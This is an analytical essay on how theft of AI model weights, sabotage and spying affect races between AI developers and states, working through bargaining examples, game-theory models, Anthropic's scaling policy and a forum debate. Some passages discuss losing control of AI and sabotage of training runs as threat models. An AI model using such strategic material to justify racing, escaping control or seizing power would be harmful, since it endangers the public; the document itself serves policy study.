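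d'Aspremont and Jacquemin judged each outcome by the sum of customers' benefits and firms' profits. By that standard, firms do too little research whether or not they cooperate, so the extra research that comes from cooperation under heavy leakage is an improvement. But the sum leaves out harm to everyone else. If faster AI development makes a catastrophe more likely, as Gan's model assumes, the same cooperation could make both companies richer and leave the public worse off.

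The argument is more encouraging for safety research. d'Aspremont and Jacquemin observed in their erratum that general research leaks more than work on a specific product, and methods for testing or controlling AI systems are often general enough for any developer to use. If most of the benefit of this work reaches competitors, each company has a reason to leave it to the others, but all of them could gain from jointly funding more of it. They could do this without agreeing to slow anything else.

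## What a developer safe from theft can do alone

A developer that nobody can steal from is more likely to win a race, so it can demand more in a negotiation. But a race can end in disaster for the winner too, so an agreement that removes this danger can leave both sides better off, even if one is much stronger.

### A deal between unequal rivals

Suppose two rivals can agree to divide 100 points however they like. If they race instead, there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing, and otherwise the winner takes all 100. If the leader has a 90% chance of winning when there is no catastrophe, it can expect 72 points from racing and its rival 8. Any deal that gives the leader between 72 and 92 points is therefore better for both than racing. If theft makes the race even, each can expect 40 points from racing, and the range becomes 40 to 60.

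| Leader's chance of winning | Racing is worth, to the leader | Racing is worth, to the rival | Leader's share in a deal that suits both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 | 40 | 40 to 60 |
| 70% | 56 | 24 | 56 to 76 |
| 90% | 72 | 8 | 72 to 92 |
| 100% | 80 | 0 | 80 to 100 |

The range is always 20 points wide, because that is what the two sides together lose on average to catastrophe. Security affects how they divide the 100 points in a deal, but it doesn't change the total they gain from one. Even a leader that is certain to win does better by giving its rival 10 points to stay out of the race. But a leader that demands 90% of the benefits may look as if it is refusing to negotiate.

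The example treats losing the race as no better than a catastrophe. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) compared this attitude to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and feared that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if the alternative was to fall behind a rival. By contrast, the physicist Arthur Compton set three in a million as the acceptable risk that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. If each side instead loses 100 points in a catastrophe, racing is worth only 52 to the leader and −12 to the rival. The rival would then rather accept an agreement that gave it nothing than race.

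### What can still prevent a deal

A leader that thinks catastrophe is unlikely sees little reason to give something up to avoid it. Suppose the leader puts the danger at 1% while its rival still puts it at 20%. With a 90% chance of winning, the leader now expects 89 points from racing, so both sides prefer a deal only if it gives the leader between 89 and 92 points. In an even race, the same disagreement leaves a range of more than 10 points. The leader's estimate of the danger matters more when the leader is likely to win, because a catastrophe would then destroy a prize it would probably have won.

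A secure leader that doesn't worry about catastrophe therefore has little reason to negotiate, and theft would give it more. But persuading it that the danger is 10% would widen the range to 11 points, about as wide as it would be if theft made the race even.

Some prizes are also hard to divide. Two states can share the revenue from AI, but they can't both have military dominance over each other. They could draw lots for it, with an 80% chance for the leader and 20% for the rival, and both would prefer this to racing. However, the loser would have to stand aside while the winner built the thing it feared, and it would have only the winner's word about how the winner would use it.

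The political scientist James Fearon gave a well-known account of why such promises fail in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). He asked why states fight when war is costly and a settlement would leave both better off. One reason is that each state has private information about its own strength and resolve, and an incentive to misrepresent it. If the leader expects to win 90% of the time and the rival thinks its own chance is 40%, the leader wants at least 72 points and the rival at least 32, which together are more than there is to share.

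Fearon's other main explanation is the commitment problem. Two states may both prefer a bargain to war, but one would have a reason to break it later, and no higher authority can make it keep its word. A state may then fight now rather than trust a rival that is growing stronger. Powell (2006) traced the commitment problems Fearon described to much the same cause, large and rapid shifts in power that can make bargaining break down.

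Winning an AI race could be a shift of this kind. Suppose the leader promises its rival 20 points for standing aside. Once the leader has the superior AI, it can keep all 100, and the rival can't stop it. Racing is worth 8 points to the rival, so it should accept the promise only if it thinks the leader is at least 40% likely to keep it. The leader could offer up to 28 points, but if the rival thinks the leader is less than about 29% likely to keep its promise, no offer is enough, and they race even though both would have preferred the deal.

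AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* argues that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure countries such as Russia. Superintelligence here means AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual work. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a forum post that applies Fearon's theory, argues that commitment problems in particular add to the risk of a pre-emptive war before any state develops superintelligence.

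Theft could ease the problem by keeping power more balanced. If the rival can copy whatever the leader builds within months, a leader that breaks its promise will soon face an equal again. In the earlier illustration, sole possession was worth 180 points without theft and about 26 with a theft every three months, so the leader would gain much less from cheating. The rival would also have less reason to attack early, because it wouldn't expect to be permanently weaker.

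But this works only if the rival can keep stealing after it signs. A leader could make a promise while it was vulnerable and then improve its security, perhaps with the help of its new AI. That improvement would be the kind of shift in power that Powell described, and the rival might act before the leader completed it. The leader would also have reason to distrust the rival's promises, because a rival with plenty of chips might steal the leader's model and suddenly overtake the leader.

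The rival also needs to trust the leader more when the race is even. The rival gives up 40 points by standing aside, and the leader will offer at most 60, so the rival must think the leader is at least two-thirds likely to keep its promise. Theft therefore helps only if it makes promises much more credible as well as making the race more even.

The leader could keep its promises credible less haphazardly by delivering what it promised in stages, while the rival still has something to withhold. For example, it could give the rival chips to control itself or access to each new model. Companies in the same country can also sign contracts that courts will enforce, so credibility is mostly a problem for states.

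Nuclear weapons may limit the problem between states too. In a chapter for Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Fearon argued that AGI is unlikely to let a state safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Even if AGI gave a state a perfect missile defence, which Fearon doubted, a rival could smuggle small nuclear devices into that state.

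If Fearon is right, the loser of an AI race keeps something that the winner can't take. Suppose this is worth 30 points, and the winner gets the other 70. Racing is now worth about 27 points to the rival, because a catastrophe could still destroy everything. The rival does better by standing aside and keeping its 30, so the deal doesn't depend on the leader keeping a promise to share. The leader also does better, because it gets 70 points instead of the 53 it could expect from racing.

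The deal depends on nuclear deterrence surviving, and on leaders believing that it will. Hendrycks and colleagues worried that AI might locate submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make missile defence work. Fearon thought such systems would be too complex to rely on without realistic tests, and that the other side would find ways around them. Karl Mueller, writing in the same volume as Fearon, warned that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about the technology, because a state might attack if it wrongly thought a rival would soon be able to disarm it.

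### Using a lead to slow down

A leading developer that can't reach a deal can slow down and still finish first if it is far enough ahead. This is the main safety argument for protecting a lead, and Aschenbrenner made it in his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*.

Aschenbrenner thought a lead of one or two years would leave a reasonable margin for safety during an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly build better ones. With that lead, a developer could, for example, spend six extra months on alignment research, which aims to make AI behave as its makers intend. It could also use its AI to develop defences against newly invented weapons. He thought a lead of one or two months would leave no room for any of this.

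He most feared the theft of a model that could do AI research itself. If China stole the weights just before an intelligence explosion, it could automate its own research even if it had been far behind. He expected that China might then skip safety precautions, and that the United States would have to hurry as well.

Aschenbrenner accepted that strict security would slow research, but he thought the country would be better off working at 90% of full speed on research its rivals couldn't steal than working faster on research they could steal. He also thought protecting weights would take years of preparation and require physically guarded data centres with no connection to outside networks. A developer that started too late would have to choose between building AI that China could steal and pausing to improve its security, at the risk of losing the lead.

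The bargaining example shows why a developer with a lead gives up less by being cautious. Suppose a leader with a 90% chance of winning can reduce the danger from 20% to 5% by slowing down, and still has an 85% chance of winning. It expects about 81 points instead of 72, and its rival expects about 14 instead of 8. In an even race, the same delay might reduce a developer's chance of winning from 50% to 25%. It would expect only 24 points instead of 40, so it would keep racing.

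This also narrows the range of possible deals. With the danger at 5%, an agreement can add only 5 points. A leader that can make itself safe by slowing down has little need for a deal, but then the lack of one also does much less harm.

An American company that China can't steal from still has American competitors close behind it. Even if the United States leads China by two years, the company can't use that time for safety work unless those competitors slow down too. That would take an agreement among the companies or a government order, so security against foreign theft doesn't remove the need for coordination at home.

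A leader may also prefer to use its lead to gain power, even when security allows it to be careful instead. If even a few months' lead in superintelligence could be decisive in war, as Aschenbrenner thought, a government would have a strong reason not to wait.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in February, sets out what the company would do with a lead. The plan applies if Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one. In that version, "highly capable" meant roughly that the model could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. Under these conditions, Anthropic promises to require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay development and deployment as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant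 lead".

Anthropic also promises in the policy to delay if every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make a strong case that the model is safe. Anthropic would then delay until it matched their precautions. But neither promise requires a delay if a less careful competitor is close behind. In April, Anthropic added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases that its promises don't cover. Version 3.4, which Anthropic adopted in July, keeps that sentence and the condition about a significant lead but defines a highly capable model differently.

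Earlier versions of the policy did not make pausing depend on competitors in this way. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes a commitment to temporarily pause training if the company's models advanced faster than its safety procedures. Anthropic explained the change by arguing that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* gives another reason for the change, that the old policy discouraged the company from admitting that a model had reached a dangerous level of capability because doing so could trigger a costly pause.

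This is good evidence that a leading developer thinks a lead gives it room to be cautious, but weaker evidence that the developer would actually stop. The promise to slow down has its own commitment problem, because Anthropic itself judges whether it still has a significant lead and can revise the policy. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, noted in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always been able to revise it.

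Theft could weaken the promise. The condition mentions only competitors that develop a highly capable model, but a stolen copy would presumably end a significant lead too. A company with poor security might also struggle to find clear evidence that nobody else will soon have such a model. If a theft went unnoticed, Anthropic might keep delaying after losing its lead.

The policy also suggests that an agreement could reduce the need for security. For its most demanding category of models, Anthropic recommends that developers have security roughly equivalent to RAND's SL4 to stop attackers outside any credible industry-wide safety regime. Developers within the regime wouldn't have to guard their weights against one another. If that worked, companies that could trust each other's precautions would spend somewhat less on security.

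### Safe from theft but open to sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang thought a state seeking dominance through AI couldn't act alone even with excellent security, because its rivals could wreck the project. They called this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after nuclear mutual assured destruction. A rival has reason to stop the project whether it expects the leader to control superintelligence or to lose control of it.

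"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a ladder of possible attacks that begins with spying on staff and facilities. The next rung is covert sabotage, which includes secretly degrading training runs or making chips fail more often, and the paper also puts the theft of weights there. Above that are open cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, then physical attacks, and finally broader hostilities. A leading developer that has protected its weights perfectly has therefore removed only one of its rivals' options.

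The leader could try to protect the whole project, but Hendrycks and colleagues doubted this was practical. Data centres above ground can't currently withstand hypersonic missiles. Burying them could make construction take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and rivals could sabotage the project during construction. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted states to agree not to fortify data centres in this way, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972 so that each stayed vulnerable to the other.

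In the bargaining example, sabotage gives the two sides more reason to make a deal than theft does. Suppose the leader has a 90% chance of winning, but sabotage stops the race half the time and leaves nobody with a prize. Racing is then worth 36 points to the leader and 4 to the rival, so both prefer any deal that gives the leader between 36 and 96. Theft moved the 20-point range of such deals without widening it, because the thief gained what the owner lost. Sabotage triples the range to 60 points because it can destroy the prize. Real sabotage might only delay a project, which would make the effect smaller.

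Hendrycks and colleagues hoped such a standoff would lead to cooperation. States could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, and a state that wanted to build better AI would have a reason to show that its project was not a bid for dominance. Eventually, countries might jointly supervise a slow process in which AI builds better AI, and negotiate how to share the benefits.

They still wanted developers to secure weights against well-resourced terrorist groups and against employees who might release a model for ideological reasons. If anyone published the weights of a model that could help make weapons of mass destruction, nobody could take the weights back. They thought such a release might be a far greater threat than theft by a rival superpower.

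But Hendrycks and colleagues opposed trying to keep out the most capable states, which is the aim of SL5. They pointed out that Chinese nationals make up at least a tenth of the research staff at most American AI companies, and that many of their colleagues might not pass government vetting either. They argued that excluding all these people would send talent to other countries, and that moving everyone else to an isolated site would make rivals more likely to escalate. Aschenbrenner, who wanted roughly this kind of security, was more afraid of a second superpower having the same model, while Hendrycks and colleagues were more afraid of terrorists having it and of a superpower that thought it was about to lose.

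Critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would keep the peace. Wildeford and Delaney argued in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that deterrence works differently for AI than for nuclear weapons, and that the rules of engagement are far less clear to states. According to AI Frontiers, they also questioned whether one state could gain a decisive advantage while the United States and China were probably only months apart. The AI Frontiers essay replies that fully automated research could let a country expand its research effort enough to turn a small lead into dominance. But if so, a rival may have very little time to notice the danger and respond.

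*Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of superintelligence, raises a related problem. It discusses an earlier proposal to enforce limits on AI, if necessary by bombing data centres. That proposal assumed that states could detect dangerous progress and stop it before anyone built smarter-than-human AI. Deterrence by sabotage relies on much the same assumption. Such deterrence would fail if the decisive advance came from a better algorithm that outsiders couldn't see, or if a few surviving data centres were enough to finish the work.

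*The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong*, a forum reply, argues that the strategy doesn't produce a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour. It also predicts that the uncertainty will make miscalculation more likely. The objection is serious because a state might secretly sabotage a competitor for ordinary economic reasons, even when nobody is seeking dominance, and the competitor would then have a reason to retaliate.

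Keeping attacks secret also weakens the threat of them. Hendrycks and colleagues noted that training runs are unpredictable even without interference, which makes many cyberattacks easier to hide. Yet they also wanted each side's readiness to attack to be common knowledge. A leader that blames a failed training run on a software fault has lost time but hasn't learned that its rival will stop it. Mueller similarly argued that retaliation is hard to threaten credibly when the victim may not know who attacked it.

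Deterrence is therefore more convincing as a reason for a secure leader to negotiate than as a stable arrangement. Strong security would block some covert sabotage as well as theft, because both often depend on hackers or insiders. A rival would then have to rely more on open attacks, which are more likely to start a war. It would also know less about the leader's work, so it might attack a project that posed no danger or fail to notice one that did.

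## Spying as a way of knowing what a rival has

A state that steals a rival's AI model also finds out how good the model is. Habryka, who thought easy copying discourages racing, considered this knowledge the larger benefit of theft. He argued that if a state can't steal its competitor's model, it can't check whether the model is decisive, and the fear that it is makes the race worse. He guessed that the best arrangement would let the major nations access one another's models.

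He compared this to counting nuclear weapons. Suppose two rivals are equal, but each sees a 30% chance that the other is well ahead. If being well behind would be terrible, each invests more to guard against it. Each then notices the other's extra investment and invests even more, although neither wanted to escalate. If they could count each other's warheads, they would see that they were level and could stop.

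For example, suppose a state loses 100 points if it is well behind, and a crash programme uses up 10 points but halves that loss. The programme is worthwhile for any state that thinks it has more than a 20% chance of being well behind. If both states put the chance at 30%, each starts a programme and wastes 10 points.

Knowledge could also start a race. With the same numbers, a state that sees only a 10% chance of being behind does nothing, but if it is behind and a spy finds out, it begins a crash programme. Habryka assumed that each side's estimate is right on average. Another participant in the discussion doubted this, and thought companies were underestimating how close both they and their rivals were to superintelligence. Habryka accepted that countries were probably underestimating it at the time, but thought they might overreact later, as they did with COVID-19.

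### Where the warhead comparison fails

The same participant pointed out that stealing a rival's model gives you the model, whereas counting its warheads doesn't give you any warheads. Having more warheads also does little to help a state build the next ones, but a model that can do AI research speeds up development of its successor. Once a state has several thousand warheads, extra ones add almost nothing, however many its opponent has. But a state that doesn't use a powerful model to build a better one may give its opponent a huge advantage. States with equal models may therefore be afraid to stop building, even though states with equal arsenals can stop.

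Habryka agreed that it was very scary for more of the world's resources to go into AI research done by the best AI. But he expected computing power to matter more than weights or algorithms. If so, a thief gains less from using stolen weights, and the theft is more like counting a rival's warheads, a way to learn what the rival has. He also wasn't sure that equality between rivals makes a race worse, since that depends on how much each side fears losing, hopes to win and fears the race itself.

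Someone else suggested giving every side limited access through an interface, so that a rival could query the model without holding its weights. Habryka thought this would bring much of the same benefit if the rival could be sure it was using the developer's most powerful model at full strength, but he doubted that anyone could be sure of that. Another participant was more hopeful, and thought that considerable effort could produce good enough checks, or that ordinary spying might provide them anyway.

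Habryka's doubt is reasonable, because a rival who sees a model solve a hard problem through an interface learns only that the developer can do at least that much, and a failure doesn't show that the developer can't solve the problem. Theft is more informative because the owner didn't choose what to show, though the owner may still keep a better model somewhere else. A spy among the senior staff might be a better way than either to find out what the developer has.

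### When knowledge makes a race more dangerous

Formal work on this subject began with a result that contradicts Habryka. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its performance is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest performance always wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster that hurts everyone equally. Winning without a disaster is worth 1, and a disaster is worth 0. Losing to a team whose AI works is worth 1 minus the enmity between the teams, so at an enmity of 1, a team considers losing as bad as a disaster.

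Armstrong and his colleagues compared three conditions. In the first, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. In the second, each team knows only its own. In the third, every team knows everyone's. They found that the danger increases as teams know more.

This ordering doesn't hold for all values, however. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster works out as follows:

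| Range of capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 56% | 42% |
| 0 to 3 | 8% | 16% |

In both rows, teams that know nothing choose full safety. When each team knows only its own capability, a weak team cuts corners to have any chance of winning. The danger is that it wins, but this happens only if its rival is weak too, which quickly becomes rare as the range of capabilities widens. When both teams know everything, the danger comes from teams cutting corners in close races, at any level of capability, and close races become rare more slowly. In this model, knowing about a rival therefore increases the danger only if capabilities vary widely compared with what a team can gain by cutting corners.

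Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, objected to the assumption that the best performer always wins. In their version, two states compete, and luck matters too. If *k*₁ and *k*₂ are their performances, then:

chance that state 1 wins = exp(*mk*₁) / [exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)]

The number *m* measures how decisive a small lead is. Suppose two states are level and one cuts its safety from 1 to 0.9. Its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 65% if *m* is 6, but only to about 52% if *m* is 1. As *m* grows without limit, the model becomes the one that Armstrong and his colleagues used.

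In the main simulation, with an enmity of 0.9 and capabilities between 0 and 1.44, the race is more dangerous when both states know each other's capability than when each knows only its own if *m* is above about 6, and safer if *m* is below that. As *m* falls and a small lead matters less, states that can see they are level become much more careful, while states that know only their own capability change their behaviour slowly. The figure of 6 applies only to that simulation, and nobody knows what value would describe the race for advanced AI. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 draft of the paper, suggests that a small lead would be more decisive if developers can reach their goal by adding computing power to known methods than if they still have to discover the right algorithm.

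The two rivals in Habryka's example are equal, and they would learn this by spying. In a highly decisive race, this is the worst thing they could learn, because each can see that a small sacrifice of safety would put it ahead. In Armstrong and his colleagues' model, two equal teams that know they are equal give up safety altogether. Learning that two states have equal numbers of warheads doesn't have this effect, because a state gains nothing from having a few more than its rival. Whether spying would calm an AI race therefore depends largely on how much a small lead in AI is worth.

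### Missiles and satellites

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrated both effects with the Cold War. In October 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force privately thought the Soviet Union might have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961, the United States had 40 and had learned that the Soviet Union had only 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues argued that a truthful account of Soviet capabilities might have prevented the race.

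This is roughly the situation that worried Habryka. Better spying on the Soviet missile programme might have prevented the early rush. It is less clear that it would have ended the race, because the United States had more than 1,000 of these missiles by 1965, four years after discovering it was far ahead.

In the space race, by contrast, the United States had underestimated Soviet progress, and President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme a low priority. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, he made the programme urgent again, and the first American satellite followed about four months later. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret from the 1970s, and Emery-Xu and colleagues thought the secrecy helped to avoid a race with its rivals. These cases fit the theory, but the researchers chose them to illustrate it, so they are weak evidence for it.

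### A follower who catches up

The models so far keep each side's capability fixed. Theft changes capability, so a model in which the follower can catch up is closer to what happens when a rival steals. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) studied two states whose technical knowledge grows at unpredictable times. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version of the technology it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better and can use more safely.

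If the two states are only moderately hostile, or if the follower is so far behind that cutting corners would hardly help, the follower won't use a risky version unless it catches up, so catching up makes a disaster more likely. But if the states are bitter enemies and the follower is fairly close, catching up makes a disaster less likely, because a follower that stays behind will gamble on a risky version when it can't win otherwise. Stafford and colleagues compared this to a footrace in which the runners slightly behind the leaders are the most tempted to take a shortcut.

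This result somewhat supports Habryka's idea that major nations should be able to access one another's AI models. If the United States and China were bitter rivals and China were close behind, theft might remove China's reason to gamble. The result also conflicts with the finding that a race between equals is the most dangerous, probably because a state in this model can wait and learn to use the technology more safely.

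The follower in the model catches up by gaining knowledge, which it can use to build a more powerful AI system or a safer one. A thief who copies a system's weights gains that system's power without necessarily understanding it any better. The model's result therefore applies better to stolen research methods than to stolen weights, and better still if the thief also takes the owner's safety research.

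### Seeing whether a rival has stopped

Spying can also show whether a rival is still racing. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that each decide when to stop development for good. Further development brings more profit but might destroy both. If each company immediately sees when the other stops, neither continues development past a certain point, because a company that stops there knows its rival will notice and stop too.

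If the news takes time to arrive, the company that stops first falls behind while its rival carries on, and the danger continues. When the average delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which both companies race until disaster is certain. A spy who reports quickly could help prevent this, even if neither company has promised anything and the spy steals no technology.

Faster news can also do harm when each company suspects that the other might never stop, so moderately good spying could be worse than poor spying. At intermediate levels of trust, the companies may be able to stop together on a known date. But if news travels fairly quickly, each would rather keep going until it has confirmed that the other has stopped, so neither stops. In one example, if the model's unit of time is a year, this happens when the average delay in news is between about 7 and 28 months. Below about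 7 months, stopping first becomes worthwhile.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), by the same two economists, models companies that can speed up and slow down as they like. It compares the case where everyone can see each company's capabilities with the case where new capabilities stay hidden until the company deploys them. The longer capabilities stay hidden, the harder mutual restraint is to sustain, because a company can build a larger lead before its rival responds. This supports Habryka more directly than the static models do, although the companies need information about each other, not copies of each other's AI models. Agreed inspections could also provide that information.

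### Keeping a model without hiding it

The models of information treat spying as a way to learn about a rival's capability. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention espionage that makes secrecy impossible as one way both sides could have full information, but in their model it doesn't improve the spy's own technology. They leave the question of spying to acquire a rival's knowledge to future research. Stealing an AI model can change the race by improving the thief's technology, so we can't tell from their results whether it would make the race safer.

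The gap between learning about a technology and acquiring it also depends on the technology. A thief who steals the design of a physical weapon may lack the materials or factories to build it. Stafford and colleagues noted that someone who steals the code of a cyberweapon has the weapon itself. AI weights are closer to the cyberweapon, though running many copies takes a lot of chips.

Some security measures stop rivals from stealing a model but do little to stop them from learning what it can do, while others do more to hide the model.

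| Measure | Effect on copying the weights | Effect on learning what the model can do |
|---|---|---|
| Strict limits on outgoing data | Makes copying slow and easier to notice | Very little, since test results fit on a page |
| Letting staff query the model but not read its weights | Blocks the easiest routes for an insider | Very little, since a spy on the staff can still test it |
| Vetting staff and limiting who knows about a project | Makes inside help harder to find | Large, since fewer people have anything to report |
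| Restricting researchers' travel and communication | Small, if the thief breaks in through the network | Large, since reports are harder to pass on |

A developer could adopt the measures in the first two rows and still leave rivals with a fairly good idea of its progress. Habryka's argument therefore counts more against secrecy than against protecting weights. But a spy's report is weaker evidence than a model the rival can test itself, and a nervous government might not believe the report.

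Algorithmic secrets are harder to separate from knowledge about capability. A description of a training method is about as small as a page of test results, so a spy who can pass on one can usually pass on the other. Compartmentalisation could help, because the people who test a model don't need to know how the company trained it. The company could limit knowledge of its methods to a small group and guard its results less strictly.

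Access through an interface has a similar problem. A rival that can ask enough questions to judge a model may also be able to distil it, and a few answers might be enough to help someone make a weapon. The developer could limit the number of questions and rule out dangerous subjects, but each limit would make it harder for the rival to tell whether it had seen the best the developer could do.

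## How a stolen model changes the time left for talks

Habryka defended theft as a way to check on rivals. In the same thread, tlevin replied with a worked example of how much time for talks a leader close to superintelligence would lose if a rival stole its best model.

### tlevin's example

Developer X has a model that can automate 90% of AI research. It has enough chips to train a much better model in four months, and that model could help it train a basically superintelligent one in another four. Its rival Y has a fifth as many chips, so the same two steps would take Y 20 months each. Y has obtained the weights of X's current model, and X knows it. Without them, Y would need about 18 months to build an equally good model, with an 80% chance of taking between 12 and 24.

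Neither developer is sure how long the steps will take. X thinks each of Y's steps could take 5 to 80 months, and Y thinks each of X's could take 1 to 16. If they are countries, each fears that the other will take it over, using superintelligence to undermine its nuclear deterrent. Their leaders think being taken over would be better than extinction, but maybe not by much. Neither side can check whether the other is keeping a promise to use, say, half its computing power for safety research.

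tlevin concluded that X could count on 17 months if Y had to build its own model first, but only 5 after a theft. At full speed, X needs 8. With 17 months, it could spend more than half its computing power on safety. It would also have time to talk to Y about verification and how to share the benefits.

The 5-month figure needs correcting because it is the shortest time X expects for just one of the two steps Y has to complete. Both totals also use the low ends of wide ranges. The table adds the times for both of Y's steps, then subtracts X's 8 months to show how long X could delay and still finish first.

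| Estimate of Y's speed | Y's time after a theft | Y's time without one | X's spare time after a theft | X's spare time without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tlevin's totals (low ends, one step) | 5 months | 17 months | None | 9 months |
| Low ends, both steps | 10 months | 22 months | 2 months | 14 months |
| Central estimates, both steps | 40 months | 58 months | 32 months | 50 months |

In each row, theft saves Y the time it would have spent building its own version of X's model. On the central estimates, Y saves 18 months, but X still has 32 months left, which is long enough for serious talks. On the low estimates, X has only two months left. The theft therefore ruins the chance of talks only if X plans for a very fast rival.

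X might well plan for a low-end case if it thinks losing is nearly as bad as extinction. But the low ends assume that Y's steps go four times faster than expected while X's still take four months each. Both developers start from the same model, so steps that are easy for Y will probably be easy for X too. If X's steps take only two months each, the low end of its range, X would finish both in four months. Y would then need 20 months, which leaves X 16 months to spare even after the theft.

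X keeps this much time mainly because it has more chips. If Y had half as many chips as X, the central estimates would leave X with 8 spare months after a theft and 26 without one. If they had the same number, X would have no spare time after a theft and 18 months without one. A theft therefore harms talks most when the leader has a better model but not many more chips.

Y's steps might also take more or less than 20 months. One participant in the thread expected a model that could do most AI research to find far cheaper ways of training equally good models, which would make a shortage of chips less of a handicap. On the other hand, Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that stolen weights reveal a model's architecture but little about how to do the research that produced it. If so, Y might need longer for its first step. Banerjee makes an exception for a model that has absorbed its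 owner's secrets, for example from training on internal documents, because a thief could ask the model for those secrets. A model that does most of X's research would probably know a lot of X's methods, so the exception may well apply here.

tlevin also described conditions in which theft would matter less. If AI is unlikely to escape human control but quite likely to help someone seize power, for example, having more developers at the frontier may be safer than having one.

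### When strong security arrives

Another participant objected that the choice was about when a developer becomes extremely secure, rather than whether it has security at all. Suppose an American company with weak security builds a model that makes AI research ten times faster. China steals it immediately, and the US government locks the company down soon after. China can't steal the next model, but its AI research is now much faster, so the United States races to build AI far smarter than humans to stay ahead. The participant argued that with strong security earlier, the United States would have had a larger lead and a better negotiating position, and would probably have waited longer to build such AI.

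In tlevin's example, the central estimates give these results:

| When X becomes secure | What Y can steal | Y's time to superintelligence | What X gains by racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any theft | Nothing | 58 months | A lead it can keep, though it has 50 months to spare |
| After Y steals the present model | The present model only | 40 months | A lead it can keep, with 32 months to spare |
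| Never | Every model | Little longer than X takes | Very little, because Y soon has a copy |

A theft followed by tight security is the worst sequence for anyone who wants X to slow down. X has lost part of its lead, but it can keep whatever it builds next, so the prospect of further thefts no longer discourages it from racing. Poor security might restrain X, but only if X expected it to last.

Habryka did expect it to last. He thought that without heroic efforts, developers would have no security against states, as is already true of practically everything people build with modern computers. He expected attackers to have a huge advantage when a system needs internet access or has to serve thousands of people, and he thought both were likely for models in commercial use. In his view, protecting weights from states would be an unprecedented achievement in computer security, so he didn't expect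 it, even though many people would want it.

Some evidence supports this view. Brundage wrote in early 2025 that companies were tightening security gradually, because doing everything at once would be very disruptive. He didn't think this would stop capable states from stealing the extremely powerful systems he expected soon. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* points out that SL5, the top level on RAND's scale, requires specialised hardware that nobody has built yet. SL5 also requires software written in-house or by an extremely reliable supplier, whereas researchers at a frontier company use a great many outside programs.

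According to a summary of Ladish's 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, SL5 was about five years of research and development away. In tlevin's example, Y reaches superintelligence in less than five years even without stealing anything. If X waited until it had its research model before starting on SL5, it would finish too late. But X could start earlier or use the model to speed up the work.

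X's security can also be useful if it only delays the theft. If the delay is a year, Y has to spend that year on its own research and reaches superintelligence after about 52 months instead of 40. So even if Habryka is right that a determined state will eventually get in, X could still gain a good deal of time.

Weak security could also leave more time for talks. A company that builds a dangerous model before it can protect it may unexpectedly have to pause its research while it installs the protection. The participant who raised the question of timing mentioned this possibility but doubted it, especially if AI arrives soon. The pause might also come too early, since it would be more useful once developers had transformative AI, presumably because they could then study it and use it for safety research.

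A leader that expects a fast rival is also unlikely to pause. If X paused for six months after the theft, it would still finish 26 months before Y on the central estimates, but four months after Y on the low-end ones. In the low-end case, X would be tempted to keep training with half-finished security, and Y might steal the next model as well.

### The theft in AI 2027

Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027*, a detailed story about how superhuman AI might arrive, in which China steals a model partway through. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The story is their best guess at what might happen. It can help readers imagine a sequence of events, but it isn't evidence that a theft would have these effects.

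The leading American company in the story is OpenBrain. By mid-2026 it has reached security level 3 (SL3), which isn't designed to stop theft by states. China has about 12% of the world's computing power for AI, and its best company is about six months behind. Chinese intelligence agencies think they can steal OpenBrain's model weights, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain would notice and tighten its security. They could take Agent-1, which would speed up Chinese research by nearly 50%, or wait for a better model and risk no longer being able to get in.

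tlevin's example leaves out this choice. A thief with one chance has a reason to wait until the model is as useful as possible, which is also when the leader has the least time left. In the story, China ends up with Agent-2, a model that triples the pace of OpenBrain's research into better algorithms, and *AI 2027* has the rivalry between the two countries intensify as a result.

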